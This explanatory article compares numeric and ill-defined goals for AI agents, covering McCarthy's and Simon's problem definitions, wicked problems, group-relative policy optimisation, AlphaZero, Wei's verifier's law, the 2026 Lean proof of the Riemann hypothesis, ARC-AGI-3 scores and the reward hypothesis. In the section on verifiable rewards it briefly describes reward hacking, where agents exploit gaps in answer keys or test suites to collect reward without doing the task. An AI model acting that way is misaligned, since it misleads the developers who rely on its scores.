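# Training and evaluating AI agents on numeric and on ill-defined goals

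## What makes a goal numeric or ill-defined

An AI agent is a system that chooses a series of actions in an environment to reach a goal. Developers train agents by optimisation, repeatedly adjusting the system so that it does better by some measure. A goal is numeric if a known procedure can compute success as a number. For example, a chess program wins or loses, and a piece of code passes a certain share of its tests. Other goals, such as writing a good report or choosing a research direction, are ill-defined because nobody can state in advance a procedure for checking success, and people can recognise it only by judgment. Researchers have argued since the 1950s about how to distinguish the two.

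Suppose an agent has to win a game of chess and write a briefing on flood defences that a minister will find useful. When the chess game ends, a few lines of code can read the final position and return a win, loss or draw, and both players' supporters will accept the result. No comparable check exists for the briefing. The minister may praise it and never open it again, or an official may think it excellent while the minister finds it irrelevant. A briefing can be short, accurate and fair to both sides, and have every other feature we might list of good briefings, yet still be useless to a particular minister in a particular week.

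*A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents* (Hartmann and Koller, 2024) treats the environment as everything outside the agent, such as the board and the opponent in chess, or the draft, the search tools and the ministry for the briefing. At each step the agent takes an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives an observation of the result. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing the next action from what it has observed so far. A reward is a number that the agent receives in training and is trained to increase. Evaluation measures how well the agent performs, usually on tasks kept out of its training. A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of their actual goal, such as the number of times the minister's office opens the file. In chess, the result of the game can serve as goal, reward and evaluation score, but the briefing has no number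 to use until somebody chooses a proxy.

Hartmann and Koller also give a formal version. A task has a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, and a function *T*: *S* × *A* → *S* that gives the next state for each action. It also has a starting state, a rule for what the agent can observe, and a goal specification *G* in ordinary language. *G* picks out a set of goal states *S*<sub>G</sub> ⊆ *S*, and the agent has succeeded when the current state belongs to *S*<sub>G</sub>. (If the goal is to answer a question, *G* picks out a set of acceptable final actions instead.) They note that "Checkmate the king" gives information about the goal states, while "Win the game" gives none. This hardly matters in chess, because the rules define a win. If the goal is to give a minister a useful briefing, no rules list the goal states, though people may well recognise a useful briefing when they see one.

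### Four tests for a numeric goal

A plain yes or no counts as a number here, 1 or 0. A goal is numeric to the extent that it passes four tests:

1. Somebody can state in advance what counts as success.
2. A procedure can check whether a given result succeeds.
3. The check is cheap enough to run as often as training or evaluation needs it.
4. Competent judges who look at the results agree with the check.

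The fourth test, which requires that judges agree, does the most to keep ill-defined goals from being classed as numeric. Without it, every ill-defined goal would become numeric once somebody picked a proxy for it. For example, counting the commas in a briefing is definite and mechanical and takes almost no effort, so it would pass the other three tests.

Chess passes all four. Harder cases tend to pass only some of them, or to pass for only one part of the job. A proof checker, for example, is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. Once the theorem is chosen, the checker's result is exact and mathematicians accept it. But the checker can't determine which theorem is worth proving, so a mathematician choosing what to work on has an ill-defined goal even if every project ends in an exact check. People must also judge whether the formal statement matches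 what they meant by the informal one.

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones, so "all tests pass" is a numeric goal. "The program works" is a different goal, because the suite covers only the inputs that somebody thought of. Experienced programmers also care whether a colleague will be able to read and change the code next year. How much their judgment differs from the test results depends on how good the suite is.

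An instruction to build a nice house in Minecraft, a video game in which players assemble structures from blocks, is ill-defined. Software can check for walls, a roof and a door, but a windowless cube with a door would pass, and nobody can write down the rest of what "nice" means. Researchers therefore score such tasks differently. For more than half of the tasks that Hartmann and Koller tabulate, the evaluation compares the agent's final state or answer with a stored one. For the Minecraft tasks in a collection named MineRL, people compare the results instead, and for another Minecraft collection, MineDojo, a specially trained model scores them. A goal inside a game is thus not necessarily numeric. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* (2026) makes the same point with the western adventure *Red Dead Redemption*, whose missions mostly have clear endings, though the game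 as a whole has no obvious way to win.

A doctor's goal is even harder to reduce to a number. Zachary Lipton, in KDnuggets' *The Hard Problems AI Can't (Yet) Touch* (2016), asked what single quantity a doctor maximises. Quality of life is hard to measure, and there is no fixed exchange rate between keeping a limb and living longer. Patients want different things, and a practice has to weigh revenue against health. Some parts of the job are numeric, since a blood pressure reading is a number and doctors agree on how to take it, but there is no agreed way to weight the parts. Lipton expected AI to stay confined to low-level pattern recognition until people had codified objectives like these. His observation about the doctor's goal still holds, but his forecast was wrong, partly because developers found ways to train agents from human judgments without anyone writing the objective down.

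### Well-defined problems

The idea of defining a problem by a test for its solutions goes back to the beginnings of AI research. In *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines* (1956), John McCarthy called a problem well-defined if there is a test that confirms a correct solution in a finite number of steps. The test may run forever on an incorrect one. In a draft *Commentary on "The inversion ..."* (1982), McCarthy recalled writing the paper in the summer of 1952 to clarify what "problem" means.

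The definition can be stated mathematically using Turing machines, which are abstract models of computers and can carry out any test. Write *f*<sub>m</sub> for the function that the *m*-th Turing machine computes. A problem is then a pair (*m*, *r*), and a solution is any input *n* for which *f*<sub>m</sub>(*n*) = *r*, so solving the problem means working back from the result *r* to an input that produces it. For example, if the machine reads a string of symbols and prints 1 when the string is a valid proof of some theorem, then proving the theorem means finding an input that makes the machine print 1.

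A goal can easily pass the four tests and still be very hard to reach. In principle, one method solves every solvable problem of this type: try all the inputs in order. Some computations never finish, so the searcher alternates among them, running each for a few steps at a time. This search will find a solution if one exists. If none exists, it never stops, and no general procedure can determine in advance whether there is a solution. McCarthy thought the method hopeless in practice and compared it to hunting for a proof by going through every possible English essay. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, the plan for the 1956 meeting that gave the field its name, contains the same definition and also calls the method inefficient. Marvin Minsky wrote in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) that searching all the paths through a game of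 chess would involve some 10<sup>120</sup> move choices.

McCarthy also noticed that a yes-or-no test doesn't measure partial success, and a searcher benefits greatly from being able to tell when it is close to succeeding.

### Three meanings of "open-ended"

McCarthy ends his paper by conceding that some worthwhile problems are not well-defined. His example is a problem that has more or less satisfactory answers but no way to decide, in reasonable time, whether a given answer can be improved. Minsky extended this by imagining a comparator, a device that picks the better of any two attempts. A comparator alone doesn't define a goal, because it doesn't mark any attempt as good enough. But if its choices are transitive, meaning that it ranks A above C whenever it ranks A above B and B above C, then progress has a definite meaning, and one can tell a machine to do its best within a time limit.

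Tasks like this are often called open-ended, meaning they have many acceptable outcomes and no fixed endpoint. The term causes confusion because a task can fit that description for three unrelated reasons.

Success may be vague, as with the minister's briefing. It may also be clear but have no upper limit, as in the task of finding as large a prime number as possible. A computer can verify that a number is prime and count its digits, but there is always a larger prime to find. In art or basic science, the aim may be to keep producing new things, using each result as material for the next without aiming for a final one.

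These properties vary independently. The prime search is numeric and unlimited. It meets McCarthy's definition only if someone sets a threshold, such as a prime with at least a hundred million digits. The briefing is vague but limited, because it runs to two pages, is due on Monday, and gains very little from further polishing once the minister has used it to make the decision. Making a country fairer is vague and has no obvious stopping point. Even an activity that keeps producing new things can be scored by counting them, although judges may find most of them trivial.

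So a deadline or a page limit removes one kind of open-endedness but doesn't make the goal any less vague. The agent also still has to decide when to stop. In most of the environments that Hartmann and Koller survey, the agent must take a special final action to declare the work finished. Some environments make the task easier by detecting a goal state automatically, which is possible only if someone has specified that state.

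### Ill-structured problems

Walter Reitman (1964), in *Heuristic Decision Procedures, Open Constraints and the Structure of Ill-Defined Problems*, classified problems by how much information they supply about the starting point, the goal and the permitted steps between them. His best-known example, from a later study, is a composer writing a fugue. The composer starts with little information except that the result must be a fugue, and even this is an "open constraint", one that is not fully specified. The composer creates the remaining constraints while writing.

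Herbert Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, took up Reitman's example and drew a different moral from it. Simon thought no formal definition of a well-structured problem was possible and listed six conditions that a problem can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

1. There is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, and a mechanical process for applying it.
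2. A "problem space" can represent the starting state, the goal state and every state that the solver may reach or consider on the way.
3. The space can represent the possible moves, including moves that the solver might consider but could not legally make.
4. It can also hold any knowledge that the solver may acquire about the problem.
5. If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the space reflects the laws of nature with complete accuracy.
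6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation.

The first and last conditions cover roughly the same things as the tests of statement, procedure and cost above. The list does not include agreement among judges.

An architect designing an original house starts with none of these. There is no criterion for judging the finished house. The space of possibilities would have to include structures such as geodesic domes and materials such as ice and camel hides. The architect also can't fully predict the building from the plans: Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, and the New York air changed the colour of the Seagram Building. The architect makes progress by breaking "house" into floor plan and structure, then structure into support, roofing, utilities and other parts. Thinking about a heating system brings up specific requirements, such as an indoor temperature of 70 degrees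 Fahrenheit when it is 5 below zero outside. By that stage the architect has an ordinary engineering problem. Simon described such work as well structured in the small and ill structured in the large. A later decision can undo an earlier one, so the finished house may violate a requirement that the design met halfway through.

More surprisingly, Simon questioned even supposedly clear cases such as chess. A chess position has a best move in principle, but no real player can compute it. A program instead maximises an approximate evaluation function as a proxy for winning, and the move that scores highest may still lose. Chess programs were weak in 1973. By 2016, as Lipton noted, a laptop could beat the world champion. The approximation has become far more accurate, but it still isn't an exact check on a single move. The result of a game is therefore a numeric goal, while "play the best move"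 is not, because checking it would take too much computation.

Simon's main argument is that a problem can be well structured for a player with unlimited computing power but not for one with limited power, because what is practicable to compute depends on the solver. Structure also depends on what the solver knows. A problem in elementary logic may defeat a program that can only manipulate formulas by fixed rules, but be easy for one that can also draw up a truth table. If a solver can bring in ideas from outside the original problem space, the problem's boundaries are no longer fixed. Simon concluded that the apparent structure of a problem is largely an illusion, which comes from confusing an idealised problem for an unlimited solver with the actual problem facing a limited one.

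A problem usually looks well structured only after somebody has done a good deal of work on it. The General Problem Solver, an early AI program, could start only after people had supplied it with a test for the solution, terms for describing the states, operators for changing them, and a table matching operators to the differences they reduce. Simon wrote, with some admitted exaggeration, that there are no well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones "that have been formalized for problem solvers". He granted that much of the effort goes into structuring problems and only a fraction into solving them afterwards, but he did not accept that all the real thinking happens during the structuring. If it did, a person given a series of similar puzzles would find only the first one a problem. Developers who write the check for a numeric goal have already done this structuring, while an agent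 with an ill-defined goal still has to do most of it.

Simon also concluded that AI would need no fundamentally new methods for ill-structured problems, since they might differ from well-structured ones only in how much knowledge is relevant. Vinod Goel (1992), in *Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces*, used recordings of people thinking aloud to dispute that the difference was so small. The paper reports results for three professional designers and for two students solving a puzzle in which letters stand for digits. Explicit deduction produced 41% of the statements in the puzzle sessions and 1.3% in the design sessions. The designers decided for themselves when to stop, and sometimes tried to change the client's problem into one that suited their expertise.

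Goel traced this to the nature of the rules. Someone who moves a rook diagonally is no longer playing chess, but an architect who persuades a client to renovate a house instead of building a new one is still doing an architect's job. The percentages deserve little weight because the sample is tiny and compares professionals with undergraduates, but the point about rules does not depend on them. That point shows that the two kinds of task differ, which Simon had never denied, and leaves open whether the same methods could handle both.

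### Wicked problems and goals that form along the way

With enough knowledge and preparation, Simon's architect can turn most of the house into solvable pieces. *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) argues that this doesn't work for social policy problems, which became known as wicked problems. Rittel and Webber held that a society with many competing values has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity. A policy on housing or crime therefore cannot be correct or incorrect in the way a proof can, and calling one optimal makes no sense without severe qualifications. In terms of the four tests, the difficulty is with the judges, who may be competent, well informed and have every relevant measurement, yet still disagree because they want different things. A planner can make the problem checkable by picking one measure of fairness, but that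 choice takes a side in the disagreement.

This is partly true of the minister's briefing, since the officials who read it may serve different interests. But a goal can also be unsettled when only one person's opinion counts. *The Boundaries of Automation* (Fourati, Schütze and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "target emergence" for tasks whose standard of success becomes definite only as the work is done. It writes the target with a time index, *G*<sub>t</sub>, because the target can change from one draft to the next. In one example, a person starts out giving equal weight to quality and cost, sees that the available options all cost about the same, and from then on cares mostly about quality. The minister might likewise ask for a summary of flood defences, read one, and realise that the real question was which towns to protect first.

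Fourati and colleagues conclude that people will stay involved in such tasks however capable AI becomes, because a person's reactions help create the target. Their argument is strongest when the preference does not exist beforehand. Often it partly exists, and an agent that had studied the minister's earlier decisions might have guessed the question about the towns and answered it in the first draft, though only the minister could confirm that the guess was right.

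## Why games and checkable tasks suit optimisation

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error, depends on a huge number of attempts, each with a result. A chess program can play that many games in a weekend, and nobody has to judge the results. If the task is to write a briefing for a minister, the minister has time to read perhaps two or three drafts over the same period.

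### How a number trains an agent

During training, an agent attempts a task repeatedly. Its policy gives every available action a probability, and in each attempt the agent runs through the task once, drawing one action after another from those probabilities. The environment returns rewards during the attempt, and their sum is the total reward. In Breakout, an old Atari game in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball, the player scores points for each brick. In chess, the only reward comes at the end of the game, so the total is the result. A training program then adjusts the policy to make attempts with above-average totals more likely and the rest less likely, and the agent starts again with the adjusted policy.

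"Better than average" requires an average. Group-relative policy optimisation, a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, gets one by having the agent attempt the same task several times. Each attempt then receives a score called its advantage:

*A*<sub>i</sub> = (*r*<sub>i</sub> − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *r*<sub>i</sub> is the reward for attempt *i*, *μ* is the group's mean reward, and *σ* is the standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread around the mean.

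Suppose the agent writes eight programs for the same exercise and two of them pass the tests. A pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, so the mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each passing program has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failing one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. If only one program had passed, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so a rare success changes the policy more than a common one.

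The update moves the policy in the direction that increases the sum of *A*<sub>i</sub> log *π*(attempt *i*), where *π* is the probability that the policy gives to the whole attempt. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the separate actions, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per action. The update therefore makes every action in a passing program slightly more likely. This is a crude way to assign credit, because if a program passes despite a pointless loop, the update makes the loop more likely too. These errors tend to cancel out over many attempts, because pointless loops also appear in programs that fail.

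If all eight programs fail, every reward and the mean are 0, so the numerator is 0 for every attempt. (The standard deviation is also 0, so programmers add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) All the advantages are then 0, and the agent learns nothing. The same happens if all eight programs pass, because every reward again equals the mean. An agent that solves a task once in a thousand tries will fail all eight attempts about 99.2% of the time. McCarthy's complaint that a yes-or-no test doesn't measure partial success is a practical problem here. Developers therefore look for tasks that the agent already solves occasionally, or give credit for partial success.

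The update uses only the numeric reward, not information about how the environment produced it. The same training method can therefore use rewards from the rules of chess, a test suite or a proof checker, but also from a procedure that measures the wrong thing.

### What a game provides

This kind of training first produced famous results in games. Google DeepMind (2026) traces its research back to the Deep Q-Network, or DQN, which learned 49 Atari games from raw pixels without game-specific engineering. DQN learns to estimate how many points each joystick action will eventually bring and usually takes the action with the highest estimate, rather than comparing attempts in groups. Like methods that compare groups, it needs a score and a very large number of attempts.

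AlphaZero, another DeepMind system, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with even less help, starting with only the rules and improving by playing against itself, without any human games. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), its only objective in chess was to maximise a score of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Its predecessor AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go in the same way, began with random moves and eventually won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaZero then outperformed AlphaGo Zero and the leading specialised programs for chess and shogi.

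Self-play avoids the problem of the eight failures. A beginner who only plays a champion loses every game, so the results barely distinguish its better play from its worse. In self-play, the beginner faces an opponent of exactly its own strength, which beats it about half the time and improves at the same rate. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, used self-play for a checkers program in the 1950s.

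Optimisation works only if the score has several properties, which games provide. The score is complete, since a player who has won at chess has done everything that winning requires. Working it out takes very little computation and a fraction of a second, and the players have no grounds to dispute it. A game's rules also cover everything that can happen in it, so a computer can reproduce the game exactly and reset it after a loss, and losing a million games uses up only electricity.

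Outside games, the last of these properties is often the hardest to get. Chelsea Finn, who was then using AI to control robot arms, told Quanta Magazine that all the celebrated game results came from worlds that a computer can simulate perfectly. A robot arm can learn some basic physics in simulation, but the simulation leaves out details of how surfaces touch, so the arm needs real practice to learn to screw on a bottle cap. Willison (2025) quotes Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, as saying that an environment must be resettable, efficient and rewardable. The minister meets none of these requirements. For example, the minister can't be reset, because reading one briefing on flood defences changes how they read the next.

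### Treating mathematics and code as games

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards applies the same loop to language models, the systems behind chatbots. The agent's actions are the small pieces of text it writes, and an attempt is a complete answer. A program then computes the reward. For a mathematics problem with a known solution, it compares the final answer with the answer key. For code it runs the tests, as in the example of the eight programs, and for a formal proof it runs a proof checker. As in a game, the agent can restart these tasks any number of times, and a wrong answer does no damage.

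The rewards for checkable tasks are usually less complete than a game score. Grading against an answer key gives full marks to a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning, and a test suite covers only some inputs. Agents sometimes exploit these gaps to get the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei drew a general forecast from this kind of training. He starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. People can make a task easier to check by preparing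 an answer key or a good set of tests, for example. This is the structuring work that Simon described, and it has to happen before training starts.

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. A task is verifiable in this sense if everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution, and solutions can be ranked from better to worse. Most of these conditions overlap with the four tests for a numeric goal, but ranking is an addition. It matters because, as in the example of the eight failures, an agent can learn from the best of eight bad attempts if the check identifies it.

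Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. One problem it worked on was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side one. Any proposed packing is easy to check, and a smaller outer hexagon is always better. Wei expected that within a few years AI would solve every solvable problem with all five properties, and that it would have a "jagged edge" of ability, much stronger on verifiable tasks than on others. Whether practice on verifiable tasks also improves an agent's work on vague ones is a separate question.

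The mechanism behind the law is sound, but the historical evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Wei points out that most proposed AI benchmarks (standard tests) are easy to verify, and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei also notes that a benchmark without a fast and agreed check would be unlikely to become popular. Few hard-to-verify benchmarks therefore exist for comparison, so AI has had few chances to fail on them.

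Alperen Keles, whose writing on verification Wei recommends, objects that easy checking is not enough as a general principle. Factoring large numbers is an example. Anyone can check a pair of prime factors by multiplying them, but if the number has hundreds of digits, guesses practically never succeed, and the multiplication doesn't show whether a wrong guess was close. Every group of eight attempts fails, so training doesn't change the policy. This doesn't contradict Wei's law, which covers only tasks that are possible to solve. But that condition makes the law less useful for forecasting, because people often learn that a problem is solvable only when somebody solves it. Keles also argues that a machine's checks depend on the person who chose them, and doubts that two people would write exactly the same tests for the same system.

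### The machine-checked proofs of 2026

The forecast has since gained a good deal of support from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It was about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

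The check took about a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code and got the same raw proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran further checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The same code also proves a more general version of the hypothesis.

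Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formal statement of the question. The checkers did not supply the question or confirm that its formal statement matched the informal one, so an error in the formal statement would have left a valid proof of something else.

The checker also gives little help in finding a proof. A theorem lacks Wei's fifth property, because a proof either passes or fails, and an almost complete one fails. In this case a person provided much of the direction. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search, starting in a simpler mathematical setting and moving to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. Other results needed much less guidance. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked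 in Lean*, cites a comparison between Alpöge's months of expert-guided work and the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

Checking the proof is separate from understanding it. Alpöge released no paper, explaining that the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of several AI models, but so far it only reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further statements that it doesn't prove. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines. The checkers accept both versions, although the new one is more than 200 times shorter, a difference mathematicians will surely care about.

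A valid Lean proof also gives no evidence that the accompanying written proof is right if the two don't correspond. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed such a mismatch in a result that OpenAI had announced about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids.

### Games the agent has never seen

AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing chess. AlphaEvolve also works on one problem at a time, which Wei considers fine because a solution to a valuable open problem is worth having even if it doesn't help with anything else. Optimising for one task at a time is not enough for an agent that must handle unfamiliar tasks, even if all of those tasks have numeric goals.

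In 2026 Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and colleagues argued that AI could not yet play new video games well, a case summarised in NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*. Agents trained by reinforcement learning master the exact situations they practised on, but a change in colours or on-screen positions can ruin their play. Programs that plan ahead, such as those for chess and Go, carry over better to new games, but they need a fast and accurate simulator, which most modern video games don't provide. Language models do poorly at games they haven't seen, and their successes at well-known ones often depend on software that engineers built for that game.

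According to the summary, the same models write code so well because programming is itself a kind of game, with clear rules, definite goals and quick feedback from tests, and language models have trained on it extensively. If so, skill at coding would be another case of mastering a single game, and weak evidence of general ability.

As a better test, Togelius and colleagues propose that an agent should learn any of the top 100 games on Steam or Apple's App Store in about the time a person needs. Popular Science reports that an older kind of agent, trained to seek novelty, could need four million keyboard inputs, or about 37 hours of continuous play, to finish a game. People usually work out even completely new mechanics in under ten hours.

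The newest results on unfamiliar games go against part of this argument. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. The agent sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and has to work out what its actions do and what its goal is. At release, people could solve all of the games, but the leading AI systems scored below 1%.

That figure measures efficiency as well as success, using a formula given in *Schema* (2026). Level 1 of a game has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. For each completed level, the agent earns the weight times (*h*/*a*)², where *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* is the number the agent took. The squared ratio is capped at 1.15, and the total is capped at the completed levels' share of the weights. Suppose a game has six levels, so that the weights add up to 21. An agent that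 completes the first three at human speed scores 6/21, or about 29%. If it takes twice as many actions, it scores a quarter of that, about 7%. An agent could therefore solve a fair number of early levels by inefficient exploration and still score close to zero.

Scores still rose very quickly. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best verified score on games that the organisers keep out of general circulation as 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% on the same set with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game, and 99.9% with a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between moves. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026)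 reported that by December GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the reasoning-preserving harness and 70.3% with the standard one, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, at 81.2%.

The large gap between the two harnesses does not support the complaint about custom software, because this harness contains nothing about any particular game. It keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories, much as a human player remembers the previous level. Some of the early failures came from discarding that reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official setup. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could retain its reasoning.

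Prior exposure is a more serious worry for the 25 games that anyone can download. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) warns that recent models may have seen material about them in training, and treats its near-perfect scores as evidence about the public set only. This problem affects the Astra results less because they come from unpublished games, although developers can still practise on the public ones and learn the general style.

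So a language model is no longer almost certain to fail at a game it has never seen. But we can infer little from the ARC-AGI-3 scores about how an agent would cope with commercial games, which may demand quick reactions, a grasp of the story and many hours of play. ARC-AGI-3 games are turn-based and fit on a small grid, and their designers excluded language and outside knowledge.

Coding and playing have also become harder to separate. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning its moves. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave coding agents a description of a game, an interface to it and an empty file, and had them write a program that would play without further help from a model. The programs beat every built-in StarCraft II opponent that plays by the normal rules, and won complete games of Civilization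 by conquest. These games are famous, so the result is little evidence of how agents would handle unfamiliar ones. But it does show that an agent can use its programming skill to play games well, at least where it can run experiments and measure the outcome.

Each level of ARC-AGI-3 has a well-defined goal, even though players, unlike chess players, start without knowing what it is. The designers wrote a winning condition into the code of every level, and the game checks it after each move.

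## Whether every goal can be written as a reward

It is easy to reward an agent for completing a level of ARC-AGI-3. Researchers in reinforcement learning often assume that a suitable reward exists for any goal, even giving a minister a useful briefing. Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, stated this assumption in 2004, and researchers now call it the reward hypothesis. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) quotes his claim that anything people mean by a goal or a purpose can be understood as maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". The scalar signal is the reward, which is a single number. The cumulative sum is the total reward over time, and the expected value is the average of that total over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is.

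In "Reward is Enough" (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton made the bolder proposal that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence and all its associated abilities, such as perception, language and social skill. "Scalar reward is not enough", a reply by Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), quotes one of the paper's examples, an agent that receives +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, the agent might have to learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, and eventually build a company. In an interview on AIhub, Sutton agreed that it was "not unfair" to summarise the idea as the claim that an agent trying to maximise reward in a general setting will become generally intelligent.

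Neither claim implies the other. An agent might become highly intelligent by collecting pebbles even if no reward could express some other goal, such as treating people fairly. And even if a reward existed for every goal, training on it might achieve nothing, as with the agent whose eight attempts all fail. Testing "Reward is Enough" would mean building agents like the pebble collector, whereas we can determine mathematically which goals a reward can express.

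### From preferences to a reward

Bowling and colleagues begin with preferences instead of numbers. A history is the full sequence of what the agent observes and does. Chance affects what happens, so each policy leads to a lottery, meaning a set of possible histories with a probability for each. Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a ranking of lotteries, and they prove that a reward can represent the ranking if and only if it meets five conditions:

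1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, either one is better or they are equally good.
2. Transitivity: if *A* is at least as good as *B*, and *B* is at least as good as *C*, then *A* is at least as good as *C*.
3. Independence: mixing *A* and *B* with the same chance of *C* doesn't change which of them is better.
4. Continuity: if *A* is better than *B* and *B* is better than *C*, then some gamble between *A* and *C* is exactly as good as *B*.
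5. Temporal *γ*-indifference: putting the same event before *A* and before *B* multiplies the gap between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which may depend on the event but not on *A* or *B*.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, based their 1940s account of rational choice on the first four conditions. Any ranking that meets them has a utility function *u*, which gives each history a number so that the better of two lotteries always has the higher average utility. The numbers only represent the ranking, so many different utility functions fit the same preferences, as Abel and Ho (2026) point out in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. For example, doubling every utility leaves the ranking unchanged.

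The condition on time turns this utility into a running total. Write *t*·*A* for an event *t* followed by the history *A*. The condition amounts to

*u*(*t*·*A*) − *u*(*t*·*B*) = *γ*(*t*) × [*u*(*A*) − *u*(*B*)]

If we set the utility of an empty history to 0 and let *B* be empty, the equation becomes *u*(*t*·*A*) = *u*(*t*) + *γ*(*t*)*u*(*A*). So *u*(*t*) can serve as the reward for the event *t*, and the same step works on the rest of the history. For three events with rewards *r*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub> and *r*<sub>3</sub>, the utility is *r*<sub>1</sub> + *γ*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub> + *γ*<sub>1</sub>*γ*<sub>2</sub>*r*<sub>3</sub>. If every factor is 1, this is an ordinary sum. Factors below 1 make later rewards count for less.

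On this reading, the hypothesis is true of only some goals, and anyone who thinks a goal can't be written as a reward should be able to name the condition that the goal violates.

### Where the conditions fail

A reward gives every option a total, so it can rank one option above another or show a tie, but it can't leave two options unranked. Suppose a planner can afford to protect either a medieval church or thirty houses from flooding, and can't rank the two. If they were equally good, a slight improvement to one, such as a thirty-first house, would decide the choice, and often it doesn't. Philosophers call such options incomparable. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes this objection to completeness, the assumption that any two options can be ranked or tied, from the philosopher Ruth Chang, with happiness and justice as possible examples.

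A forced choice may not reveal a ranking, though a defender of completeness can argue that it does. The planner must spend the money on something, but may choose arbitrarily and could choose differently tomorrow without a change of mind. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) raises the same problem with the data from which developers learn people's preferences. The people who compare the options generally have to pick one and can't answer that the two are incomparable, so a fully rational person may look less than rational. One alternative is to replace the single number with several, and to rank one option above another only if it is at least as good on all of them and better on some. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) considers rewards with several dimensions for agents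 that learn from comparisons, and drops the assumption of completeness. Such an agent still needs a rule for choosing when neither option ranks higher.

Transitivity looks like a safer assumption for individuals than for groups. A person whose preferences go round in a circle is usually making a mistake, but a group's preferences can do so without anyone making one. Suppose three officials rank three towns for flood protection: the first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. No reward can reproduce these majority preferences, because A's total would have to be higher than itself. An agent that serves a group therefore needs some other rule for combining opinions, and choosing one means taking a side, as Rittel and Webber argued about measures of fairness.

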